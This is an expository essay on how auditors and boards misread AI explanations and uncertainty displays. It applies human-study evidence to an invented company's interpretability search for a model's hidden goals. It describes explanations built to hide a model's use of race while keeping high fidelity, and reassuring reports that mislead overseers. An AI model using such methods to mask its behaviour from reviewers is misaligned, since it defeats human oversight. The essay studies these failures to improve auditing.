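The AI in the review tasks was right 84% of the time. Suppose an explanation made people accept 2 percentage points more of its right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. Accuracy would change by $0.84 \times 2 - 0.16 \times 10 \approx 0.1$ points, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. But people would have become much worse at catching the system's errors, so for an auditor, how often people accept wrong answers matters more than average accuracy.

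### Faults that nobody told the reader to look for

An auditor often has to find a fault that nobody has described in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied one common fault, reliance on an irrelevant cue. For instance, a model that reads X-rays might learn to predict arthritis from a certain hospital's tag. The researchers trained image classifiers on data with planted cues. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to an ordinary image switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

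They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge models that classified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told half the groups about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

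| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations helped somewhat. Without a warning, each kind lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, and two kinds left the sound model at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a board given that rating would probably not stop a release. People who saw influential training images rated both models the same, so their lower ratings reflected general caution. The only clear rejection came from people who knew about possible cues and also saw concept scores, which measure how much a concept chosen beforehand, such as stripes, affects the model's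 answers.

The warning also led people who saw concept scores or only predictions to rate the sound model lower. Telling readers that something may be wrong can therefore make them doubt sound models as well as notice faulty ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the methods without human readers, on X-rays as well as dogs. The highlighting methods could pick out a visible tag when the analyst supplied an image containing it, but they often highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. Both highlighting and concept scores did poorly with a blurred background, which is harder to see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a different way to score explanation methods when nobody knows the cue in advance, and argues in its subtitle that some of them may be effective. The score measures what a method can detect, but a reader may still overlook what the method detects.

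The practitioners with the census data showed the same pattern. People found faults fairly well when a question or warning pointed to them, but poorly when they had only the explanation. An auditor at the invented company will therefore probably find more faults if told which ones to look for, such as a search that skipped most layers, than if asked whether anything in the chapter looks wrong.

### An explanation that leaves out the offending part

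In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tried to deceive their participants, which nobody did in the experiments described so far. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when advising on bail. The students most clearly favored leaving out race and gender and including earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither jail terms nor missed court dates.

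Next, they wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated the model's decisions. Each matched the model on 97 to 99% of test cases. This percentage is the explanation's *fidelity*. It measures agreement between outputs, which is a weaker standard than faithfulness to the model's computation. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

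| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the preferred facts | 10% |
| Explanation without any of them | 70% |
| Explanation with the preferred facts, without race or gender | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. The misleading explanations could fit it so well because other facts in the records carry information about race and gender. As an extreme case, suppose everyone of one race in the data lives in one postcode, everyone else lives in another, and a model's decisions depend only on race. An explanation that mentions only postcode will predict every decision correctly, giving it 100% fidelity, but readers won't learn from it that the model uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that misleading explanations with perfect fidelity can exist.

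With around ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too wide for chance alone to explain. The gap appeared despite a caution that the rules showed correlations, not causes. In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated different races, and only one trusted the model.

Explanations can falsely reassure readers even when nobody intends it. When several explanations fit a model about equally well, as Mahale found for circuits, an analyst has to choose one to report and may in good faith prefer the one that looks most sensible. Readers will then tend to see the reassuring explanation.

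### Why talk of internals persuades

Psychologists have studied a related effect with explanations of human behaviour. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or circular explanation. Half of the explanations also contained irrelevant remarks about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes this study and an attempt to reproduce it.

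One of the findings is the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The circular explanation is that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The added remark is that brain scans trace the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which may be true but doesn't explain the mistake.

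In the 2008 study, the brain remarks made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience course. They did not do so for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the remarks than without. All three groups still preferred good explanations to circular ones.

A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, summarised by Väth and colleagues, covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but statistically clear effect on lay readers. The extra length of the text does not seem to cause this effect. In their own online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that the remarks raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. Ratings varied a great deal, and even the gap between good and bad explanations was surprisingly small.

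Their classroom data suggest the opposite. Between 2008 and 2022, a total of 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation, from −2 to 2. Adding the brain remark lowered the good explanation's average from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the bad one's close to zero. The students rated only a single example, and the results varied a lot from year to year, but they show that the effect does not always appear.

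The evidence that pictures of brains persuade people is weaker than the evidence that words about brains do. An early study reported that brain images make scientific claims more convincing, but by 2017, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, two reviews and several other studies had failed to reproduce that result. A striking picture of a model's features may therefore persuade people less than critics fear, although none of these studies tested such pictures.

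Accounts of a model's internals, like the brain remarks, explain behavior at a more basic level. Väth and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred such explanations across several sciences, so the appeal is not limited to neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* adds that people's sense of understanding often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate. Suppose the invented company writes in its report that its model refuses dangerous requests because it tends to refuse them. A director would notice that this explains nothing. The director might be more satisfied with "refusal features in the middle layers become active, so the model tends to refuse such requests", even though this gives no more reason to expect a refusal next time.

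The analogy is limited because the experimenters chose remarks about the brain that had no bearing on the explanation, while a white-box finding can be exactly the evidence a claim needs. The analogy applies to details that sound deep but don't support the conclusion, and lay readers have trouble telling these apart from details that do.

Readers' wishes also affect how much they trust an explanation. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a brain study. Participants judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it did not. A board that hopes to release a model is in a similar position when it reads that analysts found nothing wrong.

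### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) show that explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, and suggest why they often don't. They argue that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took as much work as the task itself. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking that paragraph may take as long as reading the passage, so many people will simply accept the answer.

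Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, explanations reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

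A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let $p$ be the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the system is wrong, $B$ the value of catching the error, and $c$ the cost of checking. If checking always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

$$p\,B > c.$$

Suppose catching an error is worth an hour of a reader's time, and the reader expects the system to be wrong one time in ten. Checking an output is then worth up to six minutes. If checking takes ten minutes, the reader will skip it, but an explanation that cuts the time to three minutes makes it worthwhile. Another explanation might leave the time at ten minutes but make the system seem more competent, so that the reader expects an error only one time in thirty. Checking is then worth only two minutes, and the reader is less likely to do it. Explanations can therefore help by lowering the time needed to check ($c$), or do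 harm by lowering the reader's estimate of the chance of error ($p$) without good reason.

This accounts for several of the results. Answering a logic question takes careful thought, and so does checking an argument for a wrong answer, so people often went along with the AI. The AI's mistakes about books were mostly easy to see. The warning about bathrooms told people where to look, which made an odd price easier to notice. Telling people in advance about irrelevant cues in the dog classifiers helped in the same way.

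The effort of checking only partly explains why people trust a system too much, because an easy check helps only if it tests the claim on which the decision depends. The bail explanations took a few minutes to read, and students could easily see whether race appeared in them. But the students needed to know whether the model used race, and they could not learn that from reading the explanations.

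Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait before an explanation appears. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that they significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the readers who most need them may benefit least.

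Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in the same experiment, these devices also made people rely less on the AI's *correct* advice, which offsets at least part of the benefit. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses a report format by asking directors which one they prefer could end up with the one that serves them worst. Asking people for their own answer first is another device of this kind, and the apartment experiments give some reason to think it works.

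### From tool users to readers of a finished report

None of these experiments gave professional auditors, directors or regulators a white-box report on a large language model. The participants judged price formulas, image classifiers and other small models, often within an hour and paid a few dollars. Applying the results to these professionals is therefore a matter of judgement, and there are reasons to expect both more and less overtrust among them.

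A director has fewer ways to check an explanation than the people in most of these studies. The practitioners with census data could open the records, run tests and write code, and most still missed most of the planted faults. The reader of a finished report can do none of this, and so effectively cannot check. Higher stakes raise $B$, which may make a director want to check, but they do not make checking possible. Auditors can sometimes get better access that lets them check, as METR has at Anthropic. Such access may reduce overtrust more than a better-written explanation would.

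Two of the experiments most closely resemble reading a finished report. In the 2020 survey, people looked at fixed charts and rated whether a model was ready for deployment, and scrambling the charts did not change their ratings. The law students in the bail study answered a yes-or-no question about deployment from a single page, and their answers depended largely on what the page omitted. Both results suggest that readers judge a report by whether it looks reasonable. But the survey participants risked nothing by approving a model, and the bail study was small and used deliberately slanted explanations.

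Auditors have advantages that the participants lacked, because they have more time, discuss findings with colleagues, and may have to answer for a bad approval. Experience seemed to help in the 2020 survey and in the 2008 neuroscience study. But a financial auditor or a safety engineer may know how to question evidence in general and still be a novice about features and circuits. Such readers may resemble the neuroscience students, who were still swayed by irrelevant remarks about the brain despite taking a course on the subject.

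Some findings probably depend on the format. The apartment experiments suggest that too many visible details distracted people from an odd case. This could easily happen with the thirty pages on internals in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, but is unlikely with a single line on a slide. Other findings seem likely to hold more widely. People were confident about charts they could not read, and they missed faults that nobody had mentioned, even when they had professional experience with such models. So if a director says a report was clear, that is only weak evidence that the director understood it.

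The invented company could try having its directors answer first. Before seeing the analysts' explanation, each director would write down how likely a hidden goal seems and how good a search would have to be to change that view. A director who wrote 10% and then learned how the method did on the test models could compare the updated estimate of 2.4% with their own reaction to the report. If they felt certain the model was safe, they would have to say what else had convinced them. The forcing experiments suggest that some directors would dislike this exercise, and that it might make the board discount sound evidence as well as weak evidence. The company would have to try it on reports about test models whose flaws it already knows before relying on it for a release.

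## How should uncertainty be shown in pictures and words?

Suppose the invented company's directors learn that the method caught 16 of the 20 flawed test models, or 80%. They also need to understand how far off that rate might be. The exact 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%, and the report's writer can draw it, put it into words or leave it out. In experiments on wind forecasts, buses, games and public statistics, choices like this changed what readers believed and sometimes what they did. None of these experiments used interpretability results, and most participants were members of the public, so the experiments are a better guide to which mistakes are easy to make than to how often directors would make them.

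### Ways to draw 16 out of 20

An error bar would have a point at 80% and a line from 56% to 94%. The line looks the same along its whole length, so it doesn't show that 78% is much more plausible than 58%, and some readers assume that every value on it is equally likely. Authors also use error bars for different quantities. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. In 49% of cases the error bars showed a standard error, which describes how precisely the researchers know an average. In 42% they showed a standard deviation, which describes how much individual cases differ, and in 5% the authors did not specify what the bars meant.

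A density plot replaces the line with a curve that is higher where a value is more plausible. Drawing one requires a starting assumption. If the analysts considered every sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally plausible before the trial, then after 16 successes in 20 the curve has the shape

$$p(s) \propto s^{16}(1-s)^{4},$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity. The curve peaks at 80% and falls away more slowly on the left. The middle 95% of its area runs from 58% to 92%, slightly narrower than the exact interval, which makes no starting assumption. To find the chance that the sensitivity is below 70%, a reader has to judge what share of the area lies to the left of that point. The answer is about a fifth, but few people could see that at a glance. A violin plot is the same curve with its mirror image attached, so that width takes the place of height.

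A quantile dotplot lets the reader count instead. The author cuts the area under the curve into 20 slices of equal probability and places one dot for each slice. For the company's method, the dots fall like this:

| Sensitivity | Dots (each is a 1-in-20 chance) |
|---|---|
| 55–60% | ● |
| 60–65% | ● |
| 65–70% | ●● |
| 70–75% | ●●● |
| 75–80% | ●●●●● |
| 80–85% | ●●●● |
| 85–90% | ●●● |
| 90–95% | ● |

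Four of the 20 dots lie below 70%, so there are about four chances in 20 that the method catches fewer than 70% of flawed models. The company also tested 20 flawed models, so a director could easily mistake each dot for a model. Using 50 dots would avoid the coincidence.

A cumulative plot lets readers find a probability without counting. Its line shows, for each value, the chance that the true figure is no higher. A reader who finds 70% on the value axis and reads 20% on the other learns that there is a 20% chance the true figure is 70% or lower.

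Hypothetical outcome plots show uncertainty through animation. Each frame marks one plausible sensitivity, perhaps 78%, then 69%, then 85%, and viewers get a sense of the uncertainty from how much the mark moves. The plots need a screen, so they can't be used in a printed board paper.

All these pictures show the uncertainty in the rate at which the method catches flawed models. To show the misses, the author could draw 20 squares and darken four. Wilke, in *Visualizing uncertainty*, suggests scattering the dark squares at random among the light ones to show how unpredictable a single trial is. A board needs both kinds of picture because the model awaiting release is a single trial.

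### Comparing two uncertain quantities

Readers often have to compare figures, for instance to judge whether one search method is better than another. Suppose two quantities $A$ and $B$ vary independently in the usual bell-shaped way, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. The chance that $B$ comes out larger is

$$P(B > A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

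where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With averages of 50 and 60 and standard deviations of 10, the result is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%. Two error bars contain all the information that the formula needs, but nobody does this calculation by eye.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 288 people, 96 for each type of display, invented measurements of two chemicals in vials of sea water and asked how many vials out of 100 would contain more of $B$ than of $A$. Across four such questions, the average error was between 38 and 60 percentage points with error bars, between 35 and 63 with violin plots, and between 9 and 13 with animated draws. When the correct answer was 76%, most people who saw error bars guessed around 20 or 25%, although $B$ had the higher average and the chance therefore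 had to be above half. The results were so poor that Hullman and colleagues checked their instructions and recordings for a mistake, but they found nothing that explained them.

People were about equally accurate with all three displays on most questions about a single quantity, though animation did better on some and worse on others. When the quantity varied widely, people who watched animated draws misjudged its average by 9.6 units, compared with 2.1 for people who could read it off an error bar. But animation can also show whether two quantities vary together, which separate error bars cannot. In one of the four questions, the two chemicals rose and fell together, and only the animation showed this. The company would face the same issue with two search methods that tend to miss the same flawed models, because separate error bars would look identical whether or not the methods' mistakes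 overlapped.

In a later experiment, animation lost almost all of its advantage over intervals. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, had 622 people play a fantasy sports game and estimate how often their team would score more points with a new player than without. People underestimated the player's effect with every display, and were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animated draws and 14.8 with intervals. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that people struggle to compare error bars, but much weaker evidence that animation solves the problem.

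The players' descriptions of their methods suggest why. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description, 62% said they relied on the distance between the two distributions and did not mention their widths. Distance on a page depends on the axis scale, which the author chooses. An analyst who plots the sensitivities of two methods on an axis from 75% to 85% will make a trivial difference look decisive.

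Kale and colleagues expected a line marking each average to make this worse, because people could then compare two clear points and ignore everything else. The effect was in the predicted direction but small. When the distributions were narrow, marking the averages increased the error in people's estimates by 0.8 percentage points. When they were wide, it slightly reduced the error for intervals and density plots, because distance was then a fairly good guide to the right answer. Marking the averages made decisions slightly worse in most conditions. An author should therefore be cautious about putting a bold point at 80%, but removing it will not make directors consider the width of the interval.

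### A precise average and an unpredictable case

Misreading the kind of uncertainty shown can do more damage than misjudging its size. An average becomes more precise as data accumulate, because its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and $n$ the number of them. The standard deviation itself does not shrink. Researchers can know the average height of a population to the millimetre and still have little idea how tall the next person through the door will be.

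Hofman and colleagues tested this with an invented sport in which players slide boulders across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 Ice Dollars. A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and a special one, which players can rent, slides 104. The standard deviation of individual slides is 15.3 metres for both, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 slides of each boulder, which gives an interval for the average that extends about one metre either way. An interval that covers 95% of individual slides extends 30 metres either way.

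People who saw the interval for the average thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars to rent it. Those who saw the interval for outcomes said 67% and offered 50. Both groups offered too much, since an advantage of seven percentage points on a prize of 250 is worth only 17.50. When the caption explained both kinds of interval, the offers moved closer together, to 72 and 54. In a second experiment, the researchers drew the interval for the average on the wider axis that suits individual outcomes. The average offer fell from 88 to 70, still well above the 52 offered by people who saw the interval for outcomes and the 49 offered by those who watched animated draws.

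Expertise does not seem to prevent the mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated effects when they saw only the interval for the average. They formed a more accurate impression when the display included both kinds of uncertainty.

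The invented company's directors could make the same error after a large trial. Suppose the analysts had tried their method on 2,000 flawed models and caught 1,600. The interval around 80% would shrink to between 78% and 82%. A director might take such a narrow interval to mean that the method is dependable, but it would still miss one flawed model in five. More testing would make the estimate of the failure rate more precise without lowering the rate itself. The squares, four dark ones in every 20, show that rate however narrow the interval becomes.

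### Do better displays lead to better decisions?

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports that showing uncertainty modestly improved people's decisions. Participants used a mock-up of a bus-arrival app to decide when to go to the stop, and earned more if they caught the bus without a long wait. With a dotplot of 50 dots, they earned on average 97% of what the best possible strategy would have. That was five percentage points more than with a single predicted time (95% interval: two to eight points), and their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative plots did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought them too difficult for the public. Both displays did better than written probabilities, whose benefit depended on which probability the text gave.

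Part of this success came from practice. Participants found out after every choice whether they had caught the bus, and people using the best displays improved by about five percentage points during the study. A board gets almost no practice like this. It approves a few models a year, and if one of them has a hidden goal, the directors may not find out for a long time, or at all. A company could let its board practice on reports about test models whose flaws the company already knows.

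Accurate uncertainty figures may matter more than how they are displayed. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), people used an AI model to help them make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. They predicted better when they also saw how uncertain the model was, and a second experiment found similar benefits for several different displays. But the researchers had used the correct answers to check that the uncertainty figures were good, which they acknowledge nobody could do in real use. An interpretability team searching a new model for hidden goals has the same problem, because it does not have the correct answer.

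The evidence suggests, though not overwhelmingly, that directors can understand the numbers in a report and still make poor decisions. In the sports game, dotplots gave the most accurate estimates but did not always lead to the best decisions about whether to pay for the player, and many people who estimated badly decided well. To compare judging with deciding, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, gave 601 people the same charts and the same five options, then asked half of them which option was best and the other half which they would choose. The first experiment found no clear difference between the groups. In the second, which was harder, the people who had to choose did slightly better, partly because they were less inclined to pick doing nothing.

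Oral and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive, and the participants had no money at stake. An earlier experiment on house buying had the opposite result, with better answers from people who only gave advice. Nobody can yet predict the direction of the gap, so testing whether directors understood a report cannot replace testing what they decide after reading it.

### Uncertainty that has no agreed number

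Some of the company's doubts are hard to show in a picture. The analysts cannot say how likely a method tested on planted flaws is to work on natural ones, because nobody has measured it. Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses their research, uses two scales to deal with it.

The likelihood scale translates probabilities into fixed phrases:

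| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Confidence is different from probability. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with very high confidence that the probability of heads is 50%. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin may also say 50%, for lack of a better estimate, but with very low confidence.

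On the likelihood scale, the company's 2.4% chance of a hidden goal after a clean search would count as "very unlikely". But the calculation assumes that the method finds natural flaws as reliably as planted ones, and that assumption would justify only low confidence. In its guidance, the IPCC expects authors to use likelihood phrases mainly where confidence is already high. By that standard, the company should not write "very unlikely" without also saying that confidence is low and why.

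Fixed phrases for probability work only if readers know what they stand for. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Giving readers the panel's table of phrases did not solve the problem, but printing the numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence helped considerably. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

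This error would often make readers too cautious, because a director who reads that a hidden goal is "very unlikely" will probably imagine a higher chance than 2.4%. The greater danger of vague words is inconsistent interpretation. Fernandes and colleagues note that people interpret the same phrase differently, and that one person's interpretation can change with the context. Two directors could agree that the risk is "low" while one has 1% in mind and the other 15%, and neither would discover the disagreement. Including a number in the same sentence as the word prevents this misunderstanding.

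*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, August 2026) tested what happens when a chart shows statistical spread and expert confidence together. In the study, 923 people played the operator of an electricity grid in an area at risk of wildfire. Each chart showed a wind speed forecast for the next hour, with a band for the statistical uncertainty, and the players decided whether to cut the power before the wind reached 50 miles per hour. They earned five cents for each correct choice, paid two cents for each power cut, and lost ten cents if they left the power on and the wind reached that speed. Under these rules, cutting the power earns more on average than leaving it on when the chance of the wind reaching 50 miles per hour is above 35%.

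In the first experiment, some charts had a caption saying that the forecasters had high or low confidence in the forecast. The low-confidence caption made players more likely to cut the power when the chance of crossing was 25%, just below the point where doing so became worthwhile, and less likely to cut it at 50% and 75%. The caption therefore weakened the forecast's influence, whether the forecast favored cutting the power or leaving it on. Fygenson and colleagues do not say whether the players were right to react this way, because nobody has worked out how much low confidence should change the decision.

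A note of low confidence in a safety report should make a board more careful if the search found nothing, but it could make the board less willing to stop the release if the search raised a flag. To avoid the second effect, the author has to say whether the doubt is about missed flaws or false alarms. For example, the report might say that the method probably misses more flaws than the trial suggests, which weakens a clean result but gives no reason to dismiss a flag.

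The caption "high confidence" made almost no difference compared with no caption, except when the chance of crossing was 95%. A plausible explanation is that people assume experts are confident unless told otherwise. If so, leaving the confidence level out of a report implies that it is high.

The second experiment added icons to the caption, and the third removed the caption and showed confidence only through the look of the band. Colours, blurred icons and bands of varying transparency had much the same effect as words. Players associated red, yellow and green with danger as well as uncertainty, so a red label meaning "weak evidence" could look like a warning about the model itself. A dark fog around the band, meant to suggest low confidence, also looked threatening. "Medium confidence" had no consistent effect of its own, so a middle category may add little. For a printed report, a sentence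 seems at least as good as any of the pictures.

### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

Authors usually leave uncertainty out of their charts. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, collected 612 charts that news organisations, statistical agencies and research institutes had published in one month. Of these, 449 presented data that encouraged readers to draw conclusions beyond the figures shown, and only 14 of the 449 displayed any uncertainty. She also surveyed 90 people who make charts professionally. In the previous year, almost half had planned to show uncertainty in a chart and then left it out. Asked why, 62% said they did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% did not have the information, 26% did not know how to calculate it and 17% did not want to make the data seem questionable. Hullman recruited them on Twitter, so they probably cared more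 about the subject than most chart makers.

The person who writes the company's report could have any of these reasons for leaving out uncertainty. Someone who never received the results of the trial on test models cannot report them. The fear of confusing people has some basis, because people read error bars badly, but that is a reason to display uncertainty better rather than omit it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge "may even have negative value if it induces unwarranted confidence".

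*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces readers' trust. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall occurred when the uncertainty was described in words, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range caused little or no loss of trust. This is another reason to express uncertainty as a number wherever the analysts have one.

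Admitting that evidence is poor has a larger effect. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, gave Americans information about how well eye protection prevents infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. As with the wind forecasts, people told nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much like those told it was high.

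If the evidence is weak, an honest author should want readers to lose some trust in it, because those who trust it less have understood it better. The company would have reason to worry only if candour about one result made directors doubt everything else its analysts say, and there is some evidence against that. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and they trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more. On both subjects, people who started out neutral or sceptical trusted the balanced message more.

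The persuasive message still won more support for nuclear power, even though people trusted it less. A developer that wants approval for a release may therefore benefit from leaving out the doubts, at least the first time. Anyone who sets rules for such reports should take that incentive seriously, because it will remain even after authors learn that honesty won't hurt their reputation.

### Which interpretability doubts fit in an interval?

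*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes noise in the data, which more data of the same kind will not remove, from gaps in knowledge. A gap in knowledge may mean that the analysts have too little data to estimate a figure precisely, or that they are using the wrong kind of model. The paper also points out that poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates give false information, however well they are presented.

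An interval around 16 out of 20 reflects how few models the company tested. Most other doubts about interpretability results need to be shown in a different way.

| Source of doubt | Can an interval or dotplot show it? | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| The trial used only 20 flawed models | Yes | Give the interval and the count |
| The search covered 1,000 of a million features | Only if the test models had the same search | Say how the analysts chose the features |
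| Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones | No agreed number exists | Name the assumption and show the result if it fails |
| Another defensible method might give a different answer | Only if the analysts run the alternatives | Show how many analyses led to each claim |
| Several explanations fit the data equally well | No | List them |
| Nobody can check a sentence about the model's internal state | No | Say what other evidence supports it |

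An interval can mislead, as in the company's own case. If the board puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10% before the search and accepts the measured false-alarm rate, the chance afterwards is 2.4%, and the interval for sensitivity gives a range of 0.7% to 5.2%. That range leaves out two possible problems. If the method is only half as good at finding natural flaws as planted ones, the chance is 6.9%. If the search had only a 30% chance of covering the place where the signs of a hidden goal would appear, the chance is 7.8%. Both figures lie outside the interval because it was calculated as if neither problem existed. Yet "2.4% (0.7 to 5.2%)" looks complete on a slide, so a director may be less likely to ask how certain the estimate is than if the slide gave only 2.4%.

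It is clearer to give the interval from the trial and then, in separate sentences, the result under each assumption that might fail. The board can then see which assumption matters most and ask the analysts to investigate it. Widening the interval to include these cases would be less clear, because the author would have to invent probabilities for the untested assumptions and the reader could no longer tell how much of the width was guesswork.

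Disagreement between methods is easier to draw, provided somebody has analysed the model with more than one method. In Mahale's study of one small model, the two most common claims contradicted each other, and came from 41.1% and 28.5% of the analyses that produced a circuit. In a plot of 20 dots, eight would stand for the first claim, six for the second and six for everything else. A regulator could see that the analysts' choices strongly influenced the answer. The caption would have to explain that each dot represents 5% of those analyses, and that eight dots do not give the first claim a 40% chance of being true, since the most popular methods could all share the same mistake.

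## What changes when a result is reduced to a badge or a flag?

A director who sees an interval can tell that the estimate might be off, but many directors see only a verdict that somebody has based on the estimate. A badge is a summary verdict on a whole system, such as a pass mark, a letter grade or "low risk", and it hides how close the system was to the threshold. A flag is an alert that marks one output, feature or event for attention. When the thing being flagged is rare, most flags are false alarms.

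### What a badge leaves out

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible reader. Suppose somebody produces a second report from a first one alone, by rounding it, blurring it or dropping parts of it. A reader who uses information perfectly can never do better with the second report, whatever that reader believed beforehand and whatever mistakes cost. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the short argument: anyone who holds the first report can make the second one from it, and then decide exactly as they would have done with the second. The converse also holds, and is much harder to prove. If every such reader does at least as well with one report as with another, the other must be a blurred version of it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*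 (2026) writes the relation as

$$\sigma' = K\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the original report, $K$ the rule for rewriting it and $\sigma'$ the result.

A badge reduces a result to pass or fail. Suppose a regulator awards a badge that means "risk under 5%". The invented company puts the chance of a hidden goal at 2.4% after its clean search, so its model earns the badge. If the analysts use the cautious figure for the method's sensitivity, the estimate is 5.2% and the model fails. The table shows what three boards with different risk limits should do.

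| Highest risk the board accepts | At 2.4% (badge: pass) | At 5.2% (badge: fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hold | Hold |
| 5% | Release | Hold |
| 10% | Release | Release |

The board with a 5% limit loses nothing, because the badge gives it the only answer it needs. The board with a 1% limit makes a mistake if it treats a pass as permission. The board with a 10% limit makes the opposite mistake if the model loses its badge under the cautious figure and the board treats that as a reason to refuse. For those two boards the right decision is the same in both columns, but the badge changes because 20 test models were too few to estimate one number precisely.

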